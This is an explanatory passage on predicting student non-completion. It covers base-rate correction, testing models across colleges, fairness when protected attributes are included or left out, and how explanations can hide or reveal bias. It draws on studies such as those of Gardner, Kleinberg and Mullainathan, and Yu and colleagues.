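Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe this kind of adjustment in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. The base-rate odds are 0.28/0.72, or 0.389, at the source institution and 0.14/0.86, or 0.163, at the neighbour. Dividing the neighbour's odds by the source's gives 0.419, and the correction multiplies the odds of each score by this ratio. A score of 50 per cent has odds of 1, which become 0.419, so the corrected score is 0.419/1.419, or about 30 per cent. Scores of 20 and 80 per cent become 9 and 63 per cent.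 In a logistic regression, the correction changes only the constant b₀, which falls by 0.87.

The correction matters when the threshold is a probability. If missing a student is four times as bad as a false alarm, both colleges should flag students whose risk is above 20 per cent, which at the neighbour corresponds to an uncorrected score above 37 per cent. If the neighbour instead has forty places and gives them to the students with the highest scores, the correction doesn't affect who gets a place, because it keeps the students in the same order.

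A college may not know this year's base rate, since the outcomes are years away. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it from the model's own output. Suppose the model has a missed-student rate of 25 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 12.5 per cent at the source, and flags 21.25 per cent of the neighbour's entrants. If q is the base rate, then

0.2125 = 0.75q + 0.125(1 − q)

so q is 14 per cent. This also relies on label shift. If successful students at the neighbour set off more false alarms, the method will mistake them for extra non-completers.

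### When the correction makes things worse

Suppose that at both colleges half of part-time students and a tenth of full-time students do not complete. Part-time students make up 45 per cent of the invented college and 10 per cent of its neighbour, so the base rates are still 28 and 14 per cent. A score of 50 per cent for a part-time student is right at both colleges, but the correction would wrongly cut it to 30 per cent at the neighbour.

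*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) states that label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, so a clear difference in AUC between source and target rules out label shift, although an equal AUC does not prove it. A lower AUC does not necessarily mean that the model is wrong about anybody. In the part-time example, the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.65 even though every score is still right, because the neighbour's students are more alike and therefore harder to rank.

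A college with one finished intake can check the model by running it on those students and comparing their average score with the share who did not complete. In the part-time example both are 14 per cent, so no correction is needed. If they differ, the college can shift every score's log-odds by the same amount until the average matches. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a clinical study, fits its correction this way. After the correction, the average will be right, but individual scores can still be wrong if the college differs from the source in more than its base rate.

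The correction also preserves the model's existing errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log-odds stays the same size after the base-rate adjustment, although the error in the probability can grow or shrink. If students the model scores at 50 per cent have a real risk of 40 per cent at the source institution, and the correction lowers that score to 30 per cent at the neighbouring one, the real risk there is 22 per cent.

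### Marist's model at four other colleges

The model that Jayaprakash and colleagues built at Marist College shows why a college should not attribute every change in a model's performance to the base rate. It used logistic regression to predict which students were at risk of not completing a course successfully. In a later semester at Marist, it missed about 15 per cent of at-risk students and had a false-alarm rate of about 13 per cent. In 2012 the researchers ran it at four partner institutions, whose students were much more likely than Marist's to be poor and to leave.

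At three of the four target institutions, the model missed about 25 per cent of at-risk students on average. At the fourth, North Carolina A&T, it missed 48 per cent. Later accounts can omit the North Carolina A&T result. Gardner and colleagues, for example, write that the model in the 2014 study identified 75 per cent of at-risk students on average at the target institutions, which is the figure for the other three.

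The false-alarm rate doubled from 13 per cent to an average of 26 per cent, and reached 43 per cent. Jayaprakash and colleagues suggest that it rose because only 7 per cent of Marist's students were at risk, and far more were at the partner colleges. But the rate is calculated only from students who succeed, so a larger share of at-risk students would not by itself raise it. Marist's model must have given successful students at the partner colleges higher risk scores than successful students at Marist. Part-time study may be one reason, since the model multiplied a part-time student's odds of being at risk by 2.4.

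The higher base rate makes flags more precise. At Marist, about a third of flagged students were at risk. If 30 per cent of a partner's students were at risk, about 55 per cent of those flagged would be at risk, given the average error rates at the three better colleges. Advisers there could therefore have found the list more useful than Marist's staff did.

Jayaprakash and colleagues think the model transferred as well as it did because its strongest inputs were students' overall grade average and their marks so far in the course, which matter at every institution. They add that it may transfer poorly to institutions that lack those records.

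### Four universities and one data format

Gardner and colleagues ran the largest test of model transfer in higher education. They spent a year working with four public US universities to put their student records into one format, covering grades, credits failed or dropped, school test scores, subjects, age, sex and ethnicity. They removed inputs that some universities lacked or defined in ways they could not reconcile. Each university trained models to predict whether its first-year students would enrol again the next autumn, and shared only the finished models. The models were trained on data from before autumn 2019 and tested on that autumn's students.

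They compared a local model with three kinds of transfer. In direct transfer, one university's model scores another university's students. In voting transfer, a student's score is the average of the probabilities predicted by the other three universities' models. Neither method needs data on the target university's past students. Stacked transfer does, because it trains a new local model with the other universities' predictions as extra inputs.

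The table gives the results for logistic regression, which did best overall. It lists the universities by the share of first-year students who left. A negative change means the borrowed model ranked students worse than the local one.

| Share who leave | Change in AUC, direct transfer | Change in AUC, voting (95% interval) | AUC gap, local | AUC gap, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | −0.04 to 0.00 | +0.03 (−0.10 to 0.15) | 0.31 | 0.26 |
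| 20% | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 6% | −0.09 to −0.04 | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.01) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 2% | −0.04 to +0.02 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.13) | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Three of the twelve direct transfers were clearly worse than the local model, one at the university where 20 per cent of students leave and two at the university where 6 per cent leave. Voting was never clearly worse, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as a local model. However, the intervals are so wide that a loss of 0.10 could have been missed at two of the universities. Stacking brought no detectable improvement, so a university with plenty of its own records gained little from the others' data.

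They measured fairness by the AUC gap, the largest difference in AUC between any two groups. The four groups were women and men who did or did not belong to under-represented minorities. They say that transfer had no fairness cost, meaning that it did not reliably widen this gap. However, the local models already had gaps of up to 0.32, so borrowed models with similar gaps were not necessarily fair. Chance also inflates the AUC gap, as it does ABROCA, and the university where 2 per cent leave probably had only a few dozen leavers in its test data. The gaps looked much smaller when the researchers compared women with men, or minority students with others.

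All these results measure how well the models rank students. The base rates ranged from 2 to 43 per cent, so the predicted probabilities could have been badly wrong without affecting the results. Under label shift, a student given a 10 per cent risk by the model from the university with the 2 per cent base rate would have a risk of about 80 per cent at the university with the 43 per cent rate. A college there that used this model with a threshold of 50 per cent would flag hardly anybody.

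The local models were also restricted to the shared format, so the study does not show how much a university loses by giving up inputs that only it records. All four institutions were public universities with the staff and data systems to take part. The researchers also stopped at autumn 2019 to avoid the pandemic. Results could be worse at a small private college, or at one whose teaching has just changed.

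### Three computer science courses

Schwerter and colleagues tested how well models transferred between a theory course and a logic course at one German university and a logic course at another. They counted students as at risk if their exam grade was 3.7 or worse, which includes narrow passes. By this definition, 62 per cent of students were at risk in the theory course, 56 per cent in the logic course at the same university and 14 per cent in the logic course at the other.

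The researchers report that random forests had the highest in-sample AUC in the first logic course, between 0.94 and 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.99 for XGBoost and 0.73 to 0.81 for Elastic Net. Because the courses were small, they chose each model's settings by cross-validation, then trained and evaluated it on all the students. A random forest can almost memorise 104 students, so an AUC near 1 is little evidence of how well it would rank the next 104. The study also does not show how well any of the models would predict new students in the same course. Some of the drop on transfer is therefore ordinary overfitting, and the researchers acknowledge that the lack of separate test data may partly explain it.

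The transferred results are a fairer test. The table gives the range of Elastic Net's AUC over the weeks of the semester.

| Trained on | Tested on theory, first university | Tested on logic, first university | Tested on logic, second university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, first university | – | 0.63–0.77 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Logic, first university | 0.53–0.80 | – | 0.50–0.64 |
| Logic, second university | 0.66–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | – |

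In the paper's main analysis, the model trained on the first logic course performed close to chance at the second university. However, the model trained on the theory course ranked the second university's students as well as it ranked those at its own. Three courses are too few to show whether a shared subject or a shared institution matters more. Timing may also matter, since the first logic course's model had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.80 on the theory course in the first four weeks, when help is most useful, but only about 0.54 in the middle of the semester.

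Random forests and XGBoost trained on the other two courses had transferred AUCs between about 0.58 and 0.75, only slightly below Elastic Net's. Their thresholds transferred worse. The researchers set each threshold to balance the two error rates in the source course, but in the target course the tree models often put nearly every student on the same side of it. Resetting the threshold to match the target's share of at-risk students helped a lot, but the researchers call this result an optimistic upper bound because it used the share at the end of the semester. A college wouldn't know that share at the start and would have to use last year's.

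The researchers then tried to recalibrate the scores with Platt scaling, which fits a small logistic regression to turn a model's raw scores into better probabilities. This worked between the two courses at the first university, but at the second university the scores still overstated the risk. That is unsurprising, because the scaling was fitted on the source course, where 56 per cent of students were at risk, compared with 14 per cent at the second university. The base-rate correction would have turned a score of 50 per cent into 11 per cent, which could have fixed the average score but not the poor ranking of students.

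The predictors also changed, and Elastic Net selected only three inputs in all three courses in the same week, two of them in week 11. Over the whole semester, though, the same broad habits kept appearing, such as starting early, working regularly and handing in most tasks. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the small samples, since Elastic Net chooses between overlapping inputs and can choose differently when a few students in the sample change. Clicks on slides and forum posts were missing at the second university because it hosted them on another site.

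### Why the two studies differ

The inputs are probably the main reason some models transfer to another institution better than others. Failed credits and grade averages mean roughly the same thing at most US universities, partly because the universities all report to the same federal authorities, whereas clicks and submissions depend on how an instructor designs a course.

The studies also had different amounts of data. Three of Gardner's universities each had at least 20,000 students to train on and the fourth had about 1,000, while the German courses had between 104 and 148. Voting also helps, because averaging several models reduces the influence of any one institution's quirks. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* reports something similar for online courses. Two fifths of the way through a course, a model trained on one other course did not work well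 anywhere, while a model trained on many other courses was the best practical option in four of six courses.

The results differ partly because the studies used different baselines. Gardner and colleagues compared borrowed models with local ones on later students. Schwerter and colleagues compared borrowed models with results on the training data, which makes the loss look larger. Only Schwerter and colleagues checked thresholds and calibration, and borrowed models might have failed those checks in the US too. Differences in base rate can't explain why ranking carried over in one study and not the other, because the US universities' base rates were also far apart and label shift doesn't affect AUC.

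A college that wants to borrow a model should therefore prefer one that relies on grades and credits, and combine several sources if it can. It should expect to retrain a model that relies on platform activity.

### Testing without pooling the records

Privacy law often makes it hard for colleges to combine their records, but they don't need to do so to test whether a model transfers. The universities in Gardner's study shared models and kept their own data. Colleges can also send code instead of models, an approach that Fields, Islam and colleagues (2026) tried with researchers at Concordia University Wisconsin, Marquette and Georgetown in *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction*.

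Concordia kept the records of 720 students, 192 of whom had left, on a server without direct internet access. It gave the researchers invented records with the same columns and plausible values, so that they could write and debug their programs. Concordia's data owner then read each program, ran it on the real records and returned summary results such as counts of right and wrong predictions. When one team needed a result for each student, the data owner added random noise to the results before returning them.

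All three teams got nearly the same overall performance, but their models missed between 58 and 63 per cent of the students who left. Every real record came from Concordia, so the study shows that outsiders can build a model without seeing the data, but it doesn't show that a model works on another university's students. The same arrangement would suit a transfer test, in which the neighbour could run the invented college's model on its own server and send back a table of flags and outcomes for each group.

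The study gives colleges reason to be cautious about sharing artificial copies of their records. In a separate test on a public dataset, Fields and colleagues trained models on software-generated data that resembled the original, and the share of the target group that the models found fell from 87 to 43 per cent. The artificial records at Concordia did not cause this problem because nobody used them to train the final model.

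Privacy protection can also hinder fairness checks. Concordia withheld counts small enough to identify somebody. If the neighbour does the same, it may have to withhold the missed-student rate for the small groups on which the invented college's model has the least data.

### What happens to fairness

A model that is calibrated for every group at the source institution can be miscalibrated at the target. At the invented college, 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B do not complete. Suppose that the rate is 14 per cent for both groups at the neighbouring institution. Under label shift within each group, a score of 50 per cent should become 39 per cent for a student in group A and 20 per cent for one in group B. The single correction turns both scores into 30 per cent, so it understates the risk for group A and overstates it for group B. When places are short, some students in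 group A will lose their places to students in group B who are more likely to complete.

Separate thresholds for each group make this worse, because they depend on the source's students. If the invented college set thresholds of 35 and 45 per cent to equalise its missed-student rates, those rates may not be equal at the neighbour. Gardner and colleagues cite research in which methods for making models fairer gave unstable results even across random splits of a single dataset, so a college shouldn't expect a fairness correction to work at another institution. The neighbour has to reset the thresholds using its own students. If it wants a separate correction for each group, it also has to check whether the law allows that.

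A shared data format limits which kinds of unfairness a college can find. Gardner and colleagues could compare only four groups, because no other combination had both students who left and students who stayed in every case. The model also can't use inputs that exist at only one college, such as a record of money trouble from its hardship fund. If it needed those inputs to identify struggling students in one group, it will miss students in that group more often, and a comparison with a local model in the same format won't reveal this. The neighbour should also train a local model on all the data it has and compare the two.

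### Explanations after a move

An explanation can describe the model accurately and still give advisers a bad reason. Gardner and colleagues compared the weights of the four universities' logistic regressions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The values were between 0.17 and 0.46, so models that ranked students about equally well weighted the inputs differently. Some of this variation is harmless, since the weight can be divided in many ways between overlapping inputs such as term grades and overall grades. But an adviser who reads the top three reasons could see a different list depending on which university's model produced it.

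The comparison group also needs to change. At the invented college, the average student has missed one assignment, and each missed assignment adds 0.4 to the log-odds. Suppose the neighbour's instructors set many small optional tasks, and the average student there misses three. If the software still compares students with the invented college's average, it will attribute 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8 to missed assignments for a typical student, which more than doubles the odds. Advisers would see "missed assignments" on nearly every screen. Using the neighbour's average removes the 0.8 from the explanation, but the score is still too high, because the model's weight reflects a college where missing a task was unusual.

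Tests of faithfulness and stability will not show that a model is out of date, because they compare an explanation with the model itself. The neighbouring college can use its own records to check the five or six inputs that appear most often as reasons, comparing non-completion rates for students with high and low values of each. If students who missed many assignments completed as often as everyone else, missed assignments should not appear as a reason, and the college should probably retrain the model without that input.

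### A test before adoption

The neighbour should decide what result would be good enough before it sees any results. Then it can work through these steps.

1. **Compare definitions.** Staff from both colleges go through the outcome and every input. They ask whether transfers count as failures, whether a login is compulsory, and in which week each number becomes available. They drop or redefine whatever doesn't match.
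2. **Run the model unchanged on a finished intake.** The neighbour records the AUC, the average score and the real base rate, and compares the AUC with the source's result on students the model had not seen, never with its result on training data.
3. **Fit the correction on that intake.** If the average score is wrong, the neighbour shifts the log-odds. It then chooses a threshold that suits its own places and costs.
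4. **Freeze everything and test on the next finished intake.** The neighbour measures calibration, the missed-student rate, the false-alarm rate and precision for all students and for each group, with intervals.
5. **Test the alternatives on the same students.** These are a logistic regression trained on the neighbour's first intake and the rule that advisers use now, such as calling everyone who failed a course.
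6. **Score a new intake without acting on the scores.** Advisers carry on with their usual rule, and the neighbour compares the two lists when the results arrive.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* uses separate patients to fit the correction, set the threshold and measure the result, so that no patient's outcome counts twice. A small college will struggle to do this within a single year. The neighbour has 140 non-completers in an intake of 1,000, and an AUC of 0.75 measured on the whole intake has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.70 to 0.80. On a third of the intake, the interval widens to about 0.67 to 0.83, which would be too wide to detect most of the losses in Gardner's table. The steps above therefore use whole intakes, and use the first both to fit the correction and to set the threshold.

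The last step takes the longest because completion takes years. Checking whether students return the next autumn gives an earlier warning, but returning is a different outcome, so the neighbour should not use it to calibrate scores for completion. The delay is worth it because a test on past students can't reveal what has changed since. If instructors made weekly quizzes compulsory last summer, quiz submissions would have been a sign of effort in both finished intakes but would be nearly useless now.

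Leaving the new scores unused for a year also prevents advisers from acting on them and changing the outcomes used to test the model. However, students whom only the model would have flagged get no extra help that year, which is a real drawback. The neighbouring institution can reduce it by letting advisers see the scores for a random half of the intake and testing the model on the other half.

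## When a simpler or more open model is less fair

A predictive model can work against one group because it is simple, and people who can see a model's reasons do not always notice that it is biased. A college that has tested a borrowed model against its own short logistic regression may still choose the regression, even if it finds slightly fewer struggling students, because advisers can follow it and staff expect to notice bias more easily in a model they can read.

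### Merging students who differ

The theoretical case against simplicity comes from Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. They study an institution that ranks people for something scarce, such as places at a selective college. Each person has a record made up of yes-or-no facts, and belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. Two people with the same full record are equally good candidates, whatever their groups. Better records, however, are relatively more common in group A. If f(x) is the quality of people with record x, and μ(x, A) is the share of the population who have that record and belong to group A, then whenever f(x) > f(x′),

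μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D)

They also rule out coincidences, such as two different sets of people having exactly the same average quality.

A simple score groups people into cells using some of the facts about them and ignoring the rest, then gives everyone in a cell that cell's average as their score. Short decision trees and models that drop some of their inputs both work this way. At least one cell must contain people of different quality, since otherwise the score would lose no information about quality. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a score by the average quality of the people it selects and by the share of them who come from group D.

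They prove that for every simple score there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both the average quality of those selected and group D's share, whatever the number of places, and better on both for some number. They also prove that adding group membership to a simple score that ignores it raises average quality but lowers group D's share, even though membership gives no further information about a person whose full record is known.

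The invented college can illustrate both, with group B as the disadvantaged group. Suppose only two facts affect a student's risk of not completing:

| Early record | Risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 380 | 100 |
| Money trouble only | 20% | 70 | 50 |
| Missed assignments only | 40% | 130 | 150 |
| Both problems | 80% | 20 | 100 |

The college wants 240 students for an honours programme and prefers those most likely to complete it. It knows who has missed assignments but has never asked students about money, so it holds a lottery among the 600 who have missed none. The table compares this with three other methods.

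| How the college picks honours students | Group A | Group B | Share who complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments only | 180 | 60 | 88.0% |
| Assignments and group | 240 | 0 | 88.4% |
| Group B students with neither problem, then assignments only | 126 | 114 | 88.6% |
| Assignments and money | 190 | 50 | 90.0% |

Among students who have missed no assignments, 88.4 per cent of group A and 86.7 per cent of group B complete, because money trouble is more common in group B. A college that cares only about completion and does not know which students have money trouble would therefore take nobody from group B. If it knew, it would have no reason to consider a student's group.

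The third method beats the first on both counts, as the first result guarantees. It separates the 100 students in group B with a 90 per cent chance of completing from the students in money trouble, whom the simple score had merged with them. But it has to use group membership to do this. The last method adds only the missing fact, and it selects fewer students from group B than the simple score does. A more complex model is therefore not automatically fairer, a point Kleinberg and Mullainathan also make with their own example.

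Hiring may offer a parallel. A field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after some localities stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race in its place.

### When the scarce good is help

In the theorem, "quality" can be any criterion for ranking people, including the risk of not completing. If the college ranks students by risk to offer them help, group B has more of the records that rank highly, so group A becomes the "disadvantaged" group in the formula.

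Suppose a college has 120 mentoring places for the students at highest risk. If it has only the assignment data, it fills them by lottery from the 400 students who have missed assignments, whose average risk is 52 per cent.

| How the college picks students for mentoring | Group A | Group B | Non-completers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments only | 45 | 75 | 62 |
| Assignments and group | 0 | 120 | 67 |
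| Assignments and money | 20 | 100 | 96 |

The first result still holds. If the college first picked the 20 students in group A with both problems, it would reach about 67 non-completers, and group A's places would rise from 45 to 54. But few colleges would call those extra places a gain in equity, since group A needs the help less.

The second result now favours group B. Every student who has missed assignments gets a non-completion score of 52 per cent, but the actual rate is 56 per cent in group B and 45 per cent in group A. The simple score therefore understates group B's risk, as the Virginia course model did for Black students. Adding group membership corrects this and gives group B more places, whereas in the honours programme it took places away from group B.

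Using the group is a crude correction, though, because it excludes 20 students in group A whose risk is 80 per cent. Asking about money reaches 29 more non-completers than that does, and still gives group B most of the places. Under Kleinberg and Mullainathan's assumptions, no ranking that ignores group gives the higher-risk group a larger share of places than ranking by the full record does, because that group is most over-represented among the riskiest records.

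Real records may not fit the assumptions. The formula has to hold for every pair of records, but a group with a higher overall risk could still be under-represented in one of the riskiest categories, such as students who fail a particular course. Merging can also do little harm, as it did when Wisconsin's researchers scored students only by their surroundings.

### Five models and nearly 2,000 students

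Tests on real students have found much less reason to worry about simple models. Kung and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable Models Do not Compromise Accuracy or Fairness in Predicting College Success*, used data on 1,971 students in ten online introductory science and technology courses at a public US university. The models used demographics, earlier grades and test scores, and activity on the learning platform in the first two weeks to predict whether a student would finish above the class median in the course, and whether their average grade over the following year would be above the class median. Kung and Yu tested each model on a course left out of its training.

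| Model | Accuracy, course result | Accuracy, following year |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.1% | 72.4% |
| Random forest | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| Decision tree | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 65.9% | 64.4% |

Logistic regression performed best on both outcomes, though its lead over the random forest was not statistically significant. Kung and Yu also tested each model's fairness by ethnicity, gender, income, first-generation status and high school grades. Logistic regression failed no more of these tests than the complex models, but it failed several. Its missed-student rates differed between groups for three of the five attributes when it predicted the course result, and for one when it predicted the following year's outcome.

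Kung and Yu warn that the model could leave disadvantaged students without help, but their results mostly suggest the opposite. The model predicted that fewer disadvantaged students would finish in the top half than actually did, so a college that flagged everyone not predicted to finish there would flag too many disadvantaged students. It overestimated the chances of Asian and Pacific Islander students, those with the best high school grades, and those whose parents had been to college, so it would miss more struggling students in these groups. The calibration results support the warning better, because among the students the model rated safest, those with the weakest high school grades did worse than their scores suggested.

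This comparison is consistent with the theorem, in which a simple score is one that ignores information. Kung and Yu gave all five models the same inputs, and a logistic regression that uses every input gives nearly every student a different score, so it does not merge students into cells, though it may weight the inputs badly. The decision tree is the closest of the five to a simple score in this sense, and it was less accurate than logistic regression on both outcomes.

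The theorem also proves that a better ranking exists, but not that anyone can find it in 1,971 records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan build theirs from the true quality of every type of person, which an analyst has to estimate. A complex model with few examples of each type will fit chance patterns. A random forest also cannot use unrecorded information. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* notes that prediction models often lack data on campus climate and family support, which may matter most to racial minorities. A complex model trained on such records is therefore also a simplification in the theorem's sense.

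The theorem also sets no minimum size for the loss. In the honours example the third method raised completion by only 0.6 percentage points, while in the mentoring example the missing fact made a difference of 34 non-completers. Kung and Yu could easily have missed a small loss, because an accuracy of 70 per cent measured on 1,971 students is uncertain by about two points either way, and a missed-student rate for a group with 100 struggling students is uncertain by about nine.

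### Leaving out race and gender

Protected attributes are the hardest case, because a model that openly uses race looks discriminatory, and removing race looks like the obvious remedy. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested the effect of removing such attributes in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, using the records of 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a large public US university. Their models used first-term records to predict whether a student would return the next autumn. One version of each model had 58 inputs, and the other left out gender, first-generation status, high financial need and membership of an under-represented minority. The researchers tested both versions on the students who entered in 2018.

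| | Missed-student rate, with the four attributes | Missed-student rate, without | False-alarm rate, with | False-alarm rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, boosted trees | 32.7% | 32.9% | 17.6% | 17.7% |
| Online, logistic regression | 33.3% | 33.2% | 18.1% | 18.0% |
| Residential, boosted trees | 45.9% | 45.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Residential, logistic regression | 46.8% | 46.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

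Removing the attributes made no detectable difference. In this test on more than 21,000 students, the boosted trees were also less than one percentage point better than logistic regression on every measure, which supports Kung and Yu's finding.

To find out why the four attributes made little difference, Yu and colleagues fitted a regression that used only those attributes and their combinations. It explained almost none of the variation in dropout (an adjusted pseudo-R² of 0.006). They then tried to predict each attribute from the other inputs, and only gender was at all predictable. The main reason at this university was therefore that the attributes were only weakly related to dropout, and other inputs acting as substitutes for them were a smaller part of the explanation.

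The gaps between groups also remained. Among residential students, the boosted-tree model treated groups unequally on all four attributes, whether or not it used them as inputs. Including the attributes changed the ranking slightly, moving online students with low financial need up the risk list by an average of 105 places out of 6,939 and those with high need down by 60. Yu and colleagues count this as a gain in fairness because it lowers the risk scores of groups that have historically dropped out more. But if the list is used to decide who gets help, those groups become slightly less likely to get it.

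They recommend including the attributes, partly because leaving them out could amount to a "colorblind" approach that ignores existing inequality. In *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* (EDM is educational data mining), Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues (2023) recommend leaving them out. On four public datasets, they found that demographics did not improve predictions once a model had earlier grades or activity data. They argue that a student's background affects results mostly through earlier performance and study time, which those data already capture. Models still put weight on demographics when analysts included them.

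A follow-up, *Investigating Demographic Features and their Connection to Performance, Predictions, and Fairness*, measured how far removing demographic features narrowed the gaps. It divided the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's, so a ratio of 1 means that the model selects every group equally often. For a logistic regression on 480 school students, most of them in Kuwait and Jordan, the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.54. It rose only from 0.78 to 0.80 on the Open University data and did not change on the other two datasets.

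Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues (2023), in *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?*, found that including sensitive attributes had only marginal effects in three years of dropout data from one programme at an Australian university. They conclude that an attribute matters when it is correlated with the outcome and the model relies on it. That fits the results from the other datasets, and it means a college can't rely on another institution's results to decide whether to include these attributes.

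A model's errors can change even when its accuracy hardly does. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of patients in treatment for opioid use, compared boosted-tree models with and without race. Both had an AUC of 0.69, but removing race lowered the false positive rate, as the study defines it, from 57 to 47 per cent for Black patients and raised it from 30 to 32 per cent for White patients.

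Removing an attribute can also make errors worse. Suppose women post less often in a course forum than equally motivated men, and the college has no direct measure of motivation. A model that includes gender can compare how often a woman posts with how often other women do. Without gender, the model will underestimate women's motivation and flag them too often.

Other inputs can also stand in for the attribute. McConvey and colleagues kept age, gender, funding source and first-generation status in their model because the college's real system uses them. They point out that postal code and first language can reveal a student's background anyway.

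### Race in a vendor's risk scores

The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) describes the aftermath of its investigation of Navigate, an advising product that EAB sold to more than 500 institutions. According to Todd Feathers, who reported the original story, EAB trained each model on two to ten or more years of the client's own student records. Reporters obtained risk data from four large public universities and found that the software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of White students. Nearly all the universities The Markup examined used race as an input, and several classed it as a "high impact predictor".

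EAB replied that its clients disagreed about the value of demographic data and that it was reviewing the use of such data with them. Administrators at Texas A&M had not known that race was an input. The university removed the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for models that did not use race, while the University of Houston made no changes.

The groups may have left at different rates, so the stronger objection is to how advisers used the scores. Navigate predicted whether students would drop out if they stayed in their current subject, and its Major Explorer feature showed how the risk might fall if they switched. An adviser could therefore respond to a flag by steering a Black student who would have succeeded in physics towards a "less risky" subject. The false-alarm rate matters most here, and the universities needed to compare it between groups.

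Removing race from the model might not have helped. Iris Palmer of New America, a US think tank, told The Markup that a model can infer race from combinations such as postal code, high school and family income. A model built on those inputs might have produced the same gaps without listing race as a "high impact predictor" that a reporter could notice.

### Explanations that hide bias and explanations that reveal it

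Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice bias that works through a proxy for gender. Participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had biased against women. Applicants' profiles showed their gender in one version and their university instead in the other, where the model marked down applicants from women's colleges.

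A chart of how much each input contributed helped people notice the model's gender bias when gender was a listed input, but not when university was listed instead. In both versions, people who saw the chart agreed more with the biased predictions. In the university version, people recognised the unfairness more often and predicted repayment for more of the women when they were told that the model favoured one group and which universities were strongly associated with women.

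An adviser who sees "postal code" as a reason for a student's score is in a similar position to the participants who saw only a university. The reason is accurate and looks neutral, but the adviser can't tell from one student's screen that postal code raises scores mainly in one group.

Irrelevant detail can make matters worse. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7 per cent accurate, less than the 94.8 per cent it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass. They showed 83 participants eight predictions with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant information.

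Participants who saw the most information, including charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates, agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the others. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the rule. The sample was small and the researchers chose the details to mislead, but a vendor's dashboard could easily contain the same sort of charts.

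*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 160 online workers in which different styles of explanation exposed different problems, such as bias across the whole model or unequal treatment of two similar people. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of the experiment, examples of similar people helped participants spot the unequal treatment, while descriptions of how each input affected the prediction made the model seem fairer.

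A college can use the same contributions that advisers see to look for bias across groups. Since the contributions from SHAP or a logistic regression always add up, the gap between two groups' average scores divides exactly among the inputs:

average score in B − average score in A = Σᵢ (average φᵢ in B − average φᵢ in A)

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i. For a logistic regression, the scores are in log-odds. If the average scores at the invented college are 40 and 20 per cent, the analyst might find that earlier grades account for nine points of the gap, missed assignments for six and postal code for five, a breakdown that advisers could not see from individual screens.

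The analyst then has to find out what the postal code represents, for example by comparing students in the same group who have similar grades and assignment records but live in different areas. If they complete equally often, the postal code is only a proxy for the group, and dropping it would have the same effect as dropping the group. If group B students leave more often than group A students with the same grades, the model without the postal code will understate their risk. The college should then look for the cause, such as money trouble, and record it.

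### How to tell which situation applies

A designer can check whether a simpler or more open model disadvantages one group by comparing models on an intake that none of them has seen. Each comparison should use the number of support places the college actually has. *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* found that the effect of including gender and race varied by model and by range of thresholds, and recommends documenting the range in which a model shows no bias.

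| What to compare | What a clear difference means |
|---|---|
| Non-completers found in each group by the short model and by one with every input | The short model has dropped something that matters for the group that loses |
| Real non-completion rates of groups A and B among students with similar scores | The model merges unlike students, so the college should look for a missing input |
| Who is on the list with and without the protected attribute, by group | The attribute affects who gets help, even if the AUC stays the same |
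| How well the other inputs predict the protected attribute, against guessing | Removing the attribute will probably leave substitutes behind |

If the first two comparisons show no clear difference, the college can keep the short model without any known disadvantage to either group. If the short model misses students in one group, adding one or two inputs may fix this while keeping it short. In the mentoring example, adding a single question about money helped more than any change of algorithm could have.

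Small colleges need to be careful with these results, because a comparison of two models depends only on the students who are on one list but not the other. If two models agree on 280 of the 300 places, each list has 20 students whom the other leaves out. A difference of 12 non-completers in one set of 20 and 8 in the other could easily be chance, so the college should combine these disagreements over several intakes before choosing a model.

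The law may restrict the live model's use of a protected attribute, but the college still needs to record group membership to make most of these comparisons.

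## What the law requires

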